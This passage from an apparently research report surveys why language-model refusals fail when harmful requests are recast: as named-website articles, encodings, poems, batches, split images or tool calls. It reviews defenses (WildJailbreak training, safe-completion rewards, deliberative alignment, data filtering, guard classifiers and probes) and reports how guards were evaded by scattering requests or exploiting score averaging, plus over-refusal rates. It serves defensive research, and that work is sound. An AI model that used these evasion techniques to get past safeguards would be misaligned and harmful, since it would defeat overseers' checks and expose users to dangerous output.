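*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on whether safety training on ordinary text could reduce harmful tool calls. Seven open models each had a single tool, which fetched a web page. Each model received harmful requests that involved a page and a harmless request to summarize the same page. All seven called the tool less often for the harmful requests, so some of the effect of safety training carried over to tool calls. But they still made many harmful calls, and in 33.6% of these the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

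The researchers then trained each model on 80 refusals in plain text and 80 ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the training data. In three models, harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. Of the other four, one used the tool noticeably less for harmless requests, two stopped using it for them, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The researchers trained each model only once, so a second run might give different results.

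Fetching a page also does no direct harm, and a model might reasonably read it before deciding how to respond. The answer it then writes matters more. Across the seven models, an average of 74.5% of harmful calls led to a harmful answer. One model rarely used the tool but still often gave harmful answers from what it already knew.

In the three successes, training on plain-text refusals still reduced harmful actions that the training didn't cover. In the Tsinghua experiment, the rate of harmful answers after similar training was 45% to 77% when software required the output to be code. One likely reason for the difference is that the models with a web tool could still reply in words, while the models required to write code could not.

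## Requests for text as a named website would publish it

A website's name implies a tone, a range of subjects and a readership, but it leaves the format of an answer mostly open, unlike a rule about JSON. Wei and colleagues suggested that naming a site absent from safety training could lead a model to write in the site's style without the caution it learned in that training.

The makeup of the web makes this somewhat plausible. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) lists the most common sites in a large web collection. Wikipedia comes first with only about 0.26% of the documents, and the top 50 also include a programming forum, a slang dictionary and a fan fiction archive. The most common 2% of sites supply 65% of the text. The remaining third or so comes from sites with about a hundred documents or fewer each, and no set of safety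 examples could mention them all. It may not need to, because a model that has learned to recognize a harmful subject could refuse whichever site the user names.

### Source names as a condition on text

A pretrained model has to guess what kind of document it is continuing, because the same words lead to different continuations on different sites. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe this with a simplified formula:

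$$P(w \mid h) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h)\;P(w \mid s, h)$$

Here w is the next token, h is the text so far and s is a possible source. The first factor is the probability that the text comes from s, given h, and the second is the probability of w if the text does come from s. The model's prediction is an average over the sources, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose there are only two sources, an encyclopedia and a forum. After the opening words of a sentence about a mayor, the next word is an insult with probability 0.001 in the encyclopedia and 0.2 on the forum.

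| Text so far | Weight on the encyclopedia | Weight on the forum | Probability of an insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names no source | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.101 |
| Names the encyclopedia | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Names the forum | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.196 |

Naming the encyclopedia makes an insult about 20 times less likely. It changes how much weight the model gives each source, but not what the model knows about either one. Castillo and colleagues point out that whoever writes the text controls those weights, and that a few sentences in the style of a forum can shift them without naming a site.

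The formula describes pretraining, but it can be extended to refusals by treating a chat assistant's replies as one more source. Suppose the assistant refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95 and an encyclopedia article never contains a refusal. If the model puts a weight of 0.98 on the assistant, it refuses 93% of the time. If the site's name cuts this weight to 0.60 and the rest goes to the encyclopedia, it refuses 57% of the time. This is a guess about how chat models work, and a real model has no tidy list of sources, but it suggests two possible fixes. A developer could train the model to keep answering as the assistant whatever site a user names, or to decline while writing an article.

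Requests for text as a named website would publish it make the two explanations for failed refusals harder to separate. Wei and colleagues class source names under mismatched generalization. But the model's tendency to continue text as the site normally would comes from pretraining, and they count that tendency among the competing objectives.

### Training with source labels

In 2019, Keskar, McCann and colleagues made the source an explicit part of training. In *CTRL*, they trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on texts that each began with a label for their origin. The model learned P(x | c), the probability of a text x given its label c. From the same opening words about a knife, it wrote a frightening scene under a horror label and a satisfied customer's comments under a product-review label. Web addresses also worked as labels, including ones the researchers made up. The model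 predates today's chat assistants and had no trained refusals to weaken.

*CTRL* shows that a label can change style and subject. Gao and colleagues measured whether it also changes how toxic or accurate the output is. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on documents that each began with the name of the source website, then removed the names for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. For comparison, they trained a standard model on the same kind of data without the names.

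In a test for toxic output, a standard model and a model trained with site names wrote 4,096 short texts with no prompt, then again with Wikipedia's address in front. The address lowered the average toxicity of both models' output, especially for the model trained with site names. With the address, that model was several times less likely to produce toxic text than the standard model was without it.

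In Gao and colleagues' test, naming Wikipedia made harmful output rarer, whereas in the 2023 experiment it made harmful answers from GPT-4 more common. The two results are compatible because they concern different harms. The toxicity scores came from a classifier, trained on human-labeled comments, that detects things such as insults and obscenity. Dangerous instructions in a calm, encyclopedic tone could easily get a low score. The models in Gao and colleagues' test also received no requests, so they had nothing to refuse, and the researchers did not study how source labels interact with later training.

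Labels affected accuracy too. On a test of common-sense questions, the model trained with site names got these results:

| Label before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 54.7% |
| 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6% |
| A trivia site | 60.9% |

The test had about 1,000 questions, so chance could explain the small drop with the 4chan label but probably doesn't explain the gain with the trivia site's label. On three other tests, the model scored 4 to 5 points higher with the trivia site's label than with 4chan's. It could evidently answer some questions correctly but did so only when the label suggested a careful source.

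When Gao and colleagues matched an invented site name to each of ten tests, the standard model's average score rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%, while the score of the model trained with source labels rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. A source name may therefore affect accuracy much less in a model that never saw such labels in training. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose whether they add these labels to their training data.

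Replacing each site's name with a random string in training gave the same average score, apparently because the strings still showed which documents belonged together. But when the trained model was used, invented names containing meaningful words helped, so a model can draw on the words in a name as well as on its memory of a site. If that holds for chat models, a made-up publication with a suggestive title might shift their writing too.

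Training with source labels also has a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments on artificial data, the labels made models worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short passage. A deployed chat model would face this situation, since users normally supply a short passage and no label.

Castillo and colleagues gave their model a separate input that describes the text it is about to write, which the prompt cannot alter. The descriptions cover 844 groups of features, such as topics and styles, instead of site names. Adversarial prompts that overrode the steering of comparable open models had much less effect on this one. The design addresses the problem in the formula directly, since the user's text no longer determines the weights by itself, but it requires pretraining a new model.

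### Recalling a site and imitating it

A model asked for a site's text can reproduce passages it memorized in training or write something new in the same style. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) measured reproduction by calculating the share of 25-character strings in a model's output, each about five words long, that appeared exactly in Wikipedia. The strings overlap, so an answer of 100 characters contains 76 of them. If 25 of those appear in Wikipedia, the score is 33%.

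They then asked ChatGPT factual questions and requested an explanation with each answer. In some prompts, they also told it to use information from a particular site. The last three rows of the table come from instructions that differed only in the site's name.

| Text | Share of strings found in Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own pages | 99.9% |
| Random documents from a general training collection | 17.0% |
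| ChatGPT, no site named | 32.8% |
| ChatGPT, Wikipedia named | 35.3% |
| ChatGPT, Reddit named | 26.5% |
| ChatGPT, GitHub named | 28.2% |

This test isolates the effect of a source name, though on harmless questions. The name alone made ChatGPT's wording more or less like Wikipedia's, but it hardly changed how often ChatGPT was right, which stayed between 31.6% and 32.9% in all four conditions.

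None of the ChatGPT scores comes close to that of a copied page, but the measure misses any quotation with a changed comma or capital letter. Weller and colleagues also read a sample of outputs. They judged 84% of those scoring between 25% and 50% to be mostly quotation, but none to be entirely or almost entirely quotation. The typical answer apparently mixed familiar phrases with the model's own wording.

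Larger models quoted more when told to use Wikipedia, while the smallest gained nothing or quoted less. Models also quoted more on subjects that came up often in the training data. Training a model to follow instructions made it respond more strongly to the request to use Wikipedia. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

Outside these conditions, a model has to rely more on imitation, and its output can sound right but be wrong. In the sample that Weller and colleagues read, 20% of the outputs with the lowest scores contained invented claims, compared with 6% of those with the highest. A model may also quote a true passage that doesn't answer the question.

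For harmful requests, imitation is probably a larger concern than recall. A model can recall only text that the site published and that appeared often enough in its training data, but it can imitate the site on any subject, using facts it learned elsewhere. For several of the 32 requests in the 2023 experiment, such as one for a threatening letter, Wikipedia had no article for GPT-4 to recall. Removing a site's harmful pages before pretraining would therefore do more to prevent recall than imitation.

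*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example of a model imitating news sites convincingly. The model, Grover, learned to write articles from a site's name, a date, authors and a headline. When it rewrote articles from known propaganda sites, human raters scored its versions 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness on average, compared with 2.19 for the originals. Grover had trained on 5,000 news sites, so it may have made the propaganda read more like ordinary news. The study doesn't show how much the site's name contributed, because Grover also received the other details and rewrote the headlines.

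### The appearance of reference work

Alternatively, GPT-4 may have written harmful Wikipedia articles because of the encyclopedia format, not the website. People ask for encyclopedia articles to learn about a subject, and encyclopedias describe crimes and weapons without recommending them. A model may therefore treat a request for an article as neutral reference work and judge the subject to be less dangerous than it otherwise would.

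Two studies from 2026 suggest that a request's apparent purpose can matter this much, although neither tested website names. *DeflectBench* (2026) measures how often models refuse to write fallacious arguments that mislead by changing the subject or attacking a person. Refusals varied sharply with the stated purpose and nearly disappeared when it was educational. The average refusal rate varied much less across 80 claims, staying between 19% and 30%.

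An encyclopedia's style can make a model more willing to answer, but it can also make the answer less harmful. Depending on the model, 89% to 99% of the educational answers labeled the fallacy as a fallacy. That warns readers and makes the text less useful for deceiving them. Counting every non-refusal as a failure would miss this difference. GPT-4's 2023 article about criticism of a religion, which Wei and colleagues labeled unclear, is a similar case.

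*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) gives an example of a harmful request that resembles ordinary work. A researcher asks for a shorter description of a study's methods, and the shorter version leaves out the use of synthetic training images. The study tested eight models on requests before and after changing one feature, to find out what the models were reacting to. When requests openly stated the facts to be concealed, refusals rose from 49% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 10.6 to 21.9 points). The misconduct was the same in both versions, so the models probably answered some of the original requests because the harm was less visible.

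This explanation also has a weakness, because the 2023 Wikipedia requests still stated the harmful subject in plain words. Unlike the shortened methods description, asking for an article did not hide the subject and could only have made the purpose seem more acceptable. Both explanations could be true, since a model may associate Wikipedia's name with neutral reference work because of the Wikipedia text it was trained on.

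### The missing test of the name

No published test since 2023 appears to have varied only the website's name in harmful requests. The direct evidence is limited and comes mainly from the 2023 experiment, in which only GPT-4 gave more harmful answers to the Wikipedia requests than to the unchanged ones. Souly and colleagues retested the technique on later models, but a retest of the same form cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of asking for an article.

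Wikipedia was also a poor choice for testing the original suggestion, which was about sites that never appear in safety training. A developer who added requests for articles to the safety examples would probably think of Wikipedia first, so the results are weak evidence about less familiar sites.

Researchers could run a better test with instructions as simple as those Weller and colleagues used. They could hold a request for an article fixed and change only the source: a well-known site, an obscure one, an invented one or none at all. With an open model, they could also count how often each site appears in the safety data. If refusals weakened most for real sites that the data never mentions, that would support mismatched generalization. If an unnamed encyclopedia had the same effect as Wikipedia, the request's resemblance to reference work would be the better explanation. If invented sites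 worked as well as real ones, the model would be responding to the words in the name rather than to anything it learned from the site.

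## Training refusals that hold in unfamiliar forms

Developers can't write safety examples for every form a request might take, so a model's refusals have to carry over to forms that nobody anticipated. Training for this can also lead to over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests. A model that refused everything unfamiliar would score perfectly on harmful requests in new forms but be nearly useless, so a fair test has to count over-refusal as well.

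### Whether larger models solve the problem

Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that scale alone would not help, because a larger model trained on the same conflicting aims would still have the conflict. As evidence, they pointed out that the same kinds of jailbreak worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, though some needed rewording.

Wei and colleagues also gave an example of scale making mismatched generalization worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow requests written in a common computer encoding, so encoding a harmful request did not get around its refusals. GPT-4 could follow them, and it answered some encoded requests that it refused in plain English. But several role-play prompts worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the larger model had different weaknesses, not just more. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

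Later evidence mostly supports them. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attackers in a competition. More capable models resisted slightly better, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the much larger recent gains to targeted work by companies, such as additional training and separate classifiers. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that larger models tended to resist better, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. But with only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 12% of the time. In three model families tested in *JailBound* (2026), a middle-sized model was more vulnerable than both smaller and larger ones.

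None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because developers usually change the safety training along with the model. But they make it unlikely that size alone is enough to make refusals hold in unfamiliar forms. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smaller models refused requests written as poems more often than larger models from the same family did. One suggested reason is that the smaller models didn't fully understand the poems, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo and encoded text.

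*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced performance on ordinary benchmarks by 33.1% for the weakest Claude model tested, but by only 7.7% for the strongest. The drop in answer quality that Souly and colleagues measured in 2024 may therefore offer less protection when a more capable model fails to refuse.

### Adding varied examples

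If refusals fail in forms that the safety data lacks, the obvious remedy is to add more forms. For *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere searched real chatbot conversations for ways that users had disguised harmful requests, and found about 5,700 distinct tactics. They used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, the collection that later went into Olmo's safety data.

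The collection contains four kinds of request: plain harmful ones, plain harmless ones that sound harmful, disguised harmful ones, and harmless ones written to look like jailbreaks. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on ordinary instruction data plus different parts of the collection.

| Safety data added | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks from another collection | Refusals of disguised harmless requests |
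|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests but did little to reduce harmful answers to disguised ones. This is much more direct evidence of mismatched generalization than the 2023 experiment, because the researchers controlled what the safety data contained. Refusals carried over better from disguised requests to plain ones, but still incompletely.

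The model trained only on harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless ones that looked like jailbreaks. It had apparently learned to treat the disguise as a sign of harm, much as Chen and colleagues' first retrained model refused harmless multiple-choice questions. Adding harmless examples fixed this and also cut harmful answers to the outside jailbreaks from 36.7% to 14.0%. This may be because a model trained on both harmful and harmless requests in disguise has to judge their content, which carries over to new disguises better than refusing odd-looking prompts.

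The outside jailbreaks are the better test of unfamiliar forms, because the researchers built their own test requests with the same tactics as the training data. Even the 14.0% may make the refusals look more reliable than they are, because people wrote those jailbreaks for chatbots of the same period, and they could well share tactics with the training examples.

### The same meaning in a different structure

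A disguised request often adds a false story or a new purpose, so it is hard to tell whether the form or the content weakened a refusal. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) studies changes in form that preserve meaning. It pairs equivalent inputs, such as a request in English and its Welsh translation. A model passes for a given kind of pair if a safe response to either input guarantees a safe response to the other.

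This property only requires consistency, which doesn't by itself make a model safe. A model that answered both versions harmfully would satisfy it, and so would one that refused every request. But if a model already refuses plainly worded harmful requests, then with this property it would also refuse them in every linked form.

The models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, were far from passing. Requests split across several images drew harmful answers 28.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.4% when the same material was in one image. Spreading a text request over several messages raised the average only from 21.0% to 24.1%, but some attacks worked in only one of the two forms. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message. Broomfield and colleagues counted any score above zero on Souly and colleagues'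 scale as a success, so these rates include some answers of little use.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite each request in plain English, and processed the original only if GPT-4o didn't refuse the rewritten version. On two kinds of image request, harmful answers fell from 44% to 6%, while mistaken refusals rose from 13% to 17%. This is strong evidence that the unfamiliar structure caused the original failures, since GPT-4o could work out what most of the requests asked for and would refuse them in plain English.

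Over-refusal also varied with structure. One Claude Sonnet model refused 69.4% of harmless requests presented in unusual image formats. Broomfield and colleagues suggest that over-refusal is worst for forms that are overrepresented in safety training compared with the rest of the model's training, as coded messages probably are. This would be the reverse of mismatched generalization, because refusals would generalize further than the model's ability to handle the form. But the test set had only 90 harmless instructions, and a model might also refuse because it can't read the image.

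Their definition covers only some of the failures this report discusses. It excludes requests for text from a named website, because naming a site changes what the user is asking for. It also excludes batches that mix harmless questions with a harmful one, because such a batch is not equivalent to the harmful question alone.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

To train GPT-5 on the safety of its answers, Yuan and colleagues score each answer with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then multiply the scores:

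$$r = h \times s$$

The helpfulness score, h, and the safety score, s, both run from 0 to 1. A serious violation of OpenAI's policy gets an s of 0, and a borderline violation gets a value between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions. A complete answer might have an h of 1 and an s of 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might have an h of 0.2 and an s of 1, for a reward of 0.2, while a refusal with useful alternatives might have an h of 0.6 and earn 0.6. OpenAI calls this approach safe-completion training. A response that gives general information but leaves out the dangerous details still counts as a refusal in the sense used here.

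Multiplying by the safety score could also help when a prompt contains a list of questions. Kim and colleagues found that public reward models increasingly favored answering every question as the list grew. When the scores are multiplied, one seriously harmful answer cuts the reward to zero, however many good answers surround it. But this only works if the safety score detects that one answer in a long response, and the filters in the KAIST study often missed the harmful question in a long prompt.

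Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts sampled from ChatGPT use. The safe-completion model gave safer answers when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe answers otherwise. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly less severe. People who compared the two models' answers without seeing OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time.

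The remaining failures were also milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole gap.

Judging the answer should make the form of the request matter less, because dangerous instructions are just as dangerous in JSON as in a paragraph. However, the experiments sorted requests by intent and topic, not by form. The reward, like direct preference optimization (DPO), also applies only to prompts used in training.

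### Reasoning from a written policy

Safe-completion training builds on the method in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which teaches a model the text of the safety policy. In most safety training, the model is shown which responses are better and has to infer the rule.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant policy in the prompt, has a model reason about how the policy applies before answering, and discards poor results. It then removes the policy from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall the policy by itself. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model that is given the policy scores the answers.

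A model trained this way might restate an unfamiliar request in plain terms before deciding what to do. In OpenAI's example, the o1 model decodes a request in its reasoning, recognizes that the user wants help evading the police, and refuses. OpenAI reported that the training generalized well to unfamiliar situations, and that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and leading models from two other companies while refusing fewer harmless requests. But o1 also differed from those models in many other ways, so its safety training may not account for all of the difference in results.

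*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes successors such as SafeChain and STAR-1, which train models on examples of safety reasoning followed by clear refusals. All of these methods assume that the reasoning influences whether the model refuses.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested that assumption on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a probe on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning, before the model had written anything meaningful. The probe predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance).

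A predictable decision could still change along the way, so they also cut the reasoning off partway and sampled eight continuations from that point. If q is the share of the eight that refused, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 1 when the eight continuations split evenly, 0.44 when one differs from the other seven, and 0 when all agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in every model, so most sets of eight must have been unanimous. The models often appeared to reconsider later, but about 74% of these apparent changes of mind came when the outcome was already almost certain.

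Turning reasoning on also did not reduce both kinds of error in any model. Three models shifted toward complying, and the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, shifted toward refusing. Other methods meant to encourage safety reasoning mostly increased over-refusal. After testing GPT-OSS-20B, Shida, Imai and Kansa likewise concluded in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) that safety training generalizes less broadly than a model's abilities.

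An early decision can still be a good one, and Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are so clear that a model needs no deliberation. Training on policy reasoning might also improve the model's first reading of a prompt, which would make it safer even if the written reasoning changed little. But their results weaken the idea that a model will correct a mistaken first reading by reasoning, as it would need to when a request takes an unfamiliar form. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen-3-8B, which still gave harmful answers to most batched questions with its reasoning on. Much larger models may deliberate more effectively, but only the companies that run closed models can probe them in this way.

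### Removing harmful documents before pretraining

All of these methods try to control what a model does with knowledge it already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. They searched the pretraining data for terms associated with biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. A weaker filter sent some flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

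They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one test of weapons-related biology. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training, on some 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing material. Safeguards added after pretraining had failed after less than a tenth as much further training.

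A model can't recall a fact it never learned, whether the user asks for a list, a data file or an encyclopedia article. In that respect, filtering the training data covers unfamiliar forms better than any refusal training does. But when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

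Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm. Two other teams removed toxic and generally harmful text from pretraining data, and after safety training their models sometimes resisted jailbreaks less well than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can write a threatening letter without knowing any rare facts, and it may need to have seen threats in training to recognize them. Many of the 32 requests in the 2023 experiment, such as those about harassment, required no rare facts either.

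The models in these experiments had no instruction training, and O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how a filtered chat assistant would respond to harmful requests.

### Missing examples or missing values

Researchers disagree about why refusals often fail when requests take unfamiliar forms. Some think the training data has gaps that better data can close. Others think models have learned a narrow habit of refusing instead of the value behind it.

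The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that "don't help people cause serious harm" should be among the easiest rules to teach a model, because it is simple, human writing is full of it, and companies have strong reasons to enforce it. Models also seem to recognize harmful requests, so if a translation or a data format is enough to make them comply, they have probably learned something narrower than the rule. The essay treats this as evidence of inner misalignment, which means that a model trained toward one goal has learned a different one that produces the same behavior in training.

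The WildTeaming results fit this account. One version of the model refused harmful requests when they were stated plainly but answered them when they were disguised. Another refused harmless requests that resembled disguised harmful ones. Both versions seem to have learned to react partly to a request's form. The KAIST probes also suggest that a model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it.

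People who favor the coverage explanation can dispute the essay's premise that nobody marks a harmful answer as good. OLMo 2's preference data included harmful answers marked as good, and correcting the labels removed most of the resulting behavior. In other experiments, training on a few hundred preference pairs repaired refusals in batches, and CodeShield taught models to write harmless code when they could not refuse in words. If ordinary changes to the data fix these failures, there is less reason to infer a deeper flaw.

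The obvious objection is that researchers made each repair after they knew which form had failed. A person who cared about preventing harm wouldn't need separate lessons for lists and computer code. The essay describes a long history in which companies fix one jailbreak and users find the next. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards are improving, but every system the institute tested could still be bypassed.

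Commenters on the essay raised two other objections. One was that being fooled is different from having bad values. Some jailbreaks use a false story in which helping would be right, and a well-meaning assistant might believe it. This defense is reasonable for those cases, but it hardly applies to a request for JSON or a list of math problems, which gives the model no false reason to help. An encyclopedia request is less clear-cut because it may suggest an educational purpose.

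The other objection was that a language model can play many characters, so a role-play prompt may replace the well-behaved assistant with another character without changing the assistant's values. The essay's author replied that users need the whole model to be safe, so training also has to keep the model acting as the assistant. Website names might weaken refusals partly by bringing out another character. With constrained decoding, software forces the failure on the model, so the failure is little evidence of what the model values.

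The coverage explanation seems right about many individual failures, and the narrow-habit explanation seems right about how refusals generalize from plain examples. They predict different results as developers add more forms. Researchers could train copies of a model on two, four, eight and sixteen forms, keeping the total number of examples constant and including harmless requests in every form, then test each copy on forms left out of all the training sets. If harmful answers in the new forms fell steadily toward zero without more over-refusal, the model would be learning something general from the wider coverage. If it still failed on each new form about as often as on the first, it would only be learning a separate habit for each form. Even a good result wouldn't show that the model had learned a value, because a broad enough habit of refusing would produce the same result.

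## Guard models that check requests and answers

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may not refuse them in every form, so many companies also use guard models to check requests or answers for harm. A guard model does not carry out the user's instructions, so a rule about format should interfere less with its check. But it also learns from examples, and its training can have gaps too.

### Checking the request, the answer or both

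A guard that checks requests can stop a harmful one before the model uses any computation to answer it, but the guard has to detect the harm in whatever form the user chose.

A guard that checks answers avoids some of this difficulty, much as safe-completion training does by scoring the answer. It can check for harmful information without interpreting the request, and it doesn't need to block a refusal. But the answer may also have an unusual format, such as JSON or an encyclopedia article, and a guard trained mainly on ordinary replies could miss the harm in it.

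Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for requests and another for answers. The second checked each answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two weaknesses in that design. Users could scatter the parts of a harmful request through harmless text, so the first classifier didn't detect it. They could also get answers whose harmful meaning was clear only from the request, which the second classifier never received. But two such methods of evading the classifiers also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test, from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

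The researchers then had a single classifier read each answer together with its request. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, less than half the rate. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance, since the new design would do at least this well about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally strong. The better argument for the new design is that a classifier needs to read both the request and the answer to detect a meaning that depends on both.

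### Judging a mixed prompt part by part

Kim and colleagues found that filters flagged far fewer harmful questions in large batches than when the same questions came alone. A guard that gives one score to a whole prompt could miss a harmful question if the harmless parts lower that score. Suppose a guard scores each question from 0 to 1, averages the scores, and blocks any prompt that averages above 0.5. If one harmful question scores 0.9 and nine harmless ones score 0.02 each, the average is about 0.11 and the guard lets the prompt through.

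| Prompt | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question alone | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| With one harmless question | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| With eight harmless questions | 0.12 | 0.90 |

A guard that averaged the scores would let the prompt through once it contained one harmless question, while a guard that used the highest score would block all three prompts.

Some probes average over the tokens in a prompt, much as a guard could average the scores of separate questions, though most guards don't literally do that. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging over every token diluted the signal when only a small part of a long prompt was harmful. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens handled long prompts better. The KAIST measurements suggest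 that such probes could also help with batches, since the harm signal was strong at the harmful question and faded only by the end of the prompt.

Relying on the highest score also means that one stray token can block a harmless prompt. A compromise is to keep a running average and block the prompt if that average ever passes the limit:

$$m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}$$

Here s_t is the score of token t, m_t is the running average after that token, and α sets how quickly old scores lose their influence. Suppose α is 0.5, the limit is 0.6 and the running average is 0.02. A single token with a score of 0.9 raises the average to 0.46, and a harmless token then lowers it to 0.24, so the guard doesn't block the prompt. Two tokens in a row with scores of 0.9 raise it to 0.68, and the guard blocks the prompt. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't undo the block, however long it is.

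More parts still mean more chances of a false alarm. If each harmless part had an independent 0.1% chance of setting off the guard, a document with 100 harmless parts would set it off 9.5% of the time. A developer could raise the threshold to compensate, but the guard would then miss more harmful parts.

Separate checks also take more computation when the guard is a language model. Suppose its instructions take 1,000 tokens and each of nine questions takes 40. The guard processes 1,360 tokens if it checks the questions together and 9,360, about seven times as many, if it checks them separately. Storing and reusing the computation for the shared instructions can save much of the difference.

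A guard model needs to check the whole prompt as well as its parts, because some harm appears only when the parts are read together, as in the scattered requests that got past Anthropic's first system. A question may also depend on an earlier one for its meaning, and ordinary text doesn't always divide neatly into items.

### Whether a guard must understand what the model understands

Wei and colleagues argued that safeguards, including filters, should be as sophisticated as the model, a view they called safety-capability parity. A weaker filter will miss harmful text that it can't interpret, such as a request or answer in an encoding that only the model understands. They pointed out that people who label responses can have the same problem, which they expected to grow because more capable models might produce harmful text that is more subtly disguised.

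The argument is convincing for encoded text but less so for lists, JSON and encyclopedia articles, which even a small model can usually read. A lack of understanding also doesn't explain why detection dropped on batches, because the harmful questions were the same. A guard as capable as the model could make the same mistake if its training or scoring were poorly suited to mixed prompts.

Checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one being guarded could also double the cost of a service, according to Kramár and colleagues. They reduced the cost by letting a probe decide the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination cost about one fiftieth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Flash check everything, and it made fewer errors, although the margins of error were wide. However, the language model can't correct the probe's confident mistakes, because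 it never receives those cases. Kramár and colleagues also found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

A probe can roughly match the abilities of the model it protects with less computation than a separate guard model. It reads the protected model's activations, so it can use what that model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information from a model. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The team estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

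### What theory rules out

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), gives a mathematical version of the parity argument. Its main result concerns filters that read only the prompt, and it rests on four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's designers can send prompts to the model, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.
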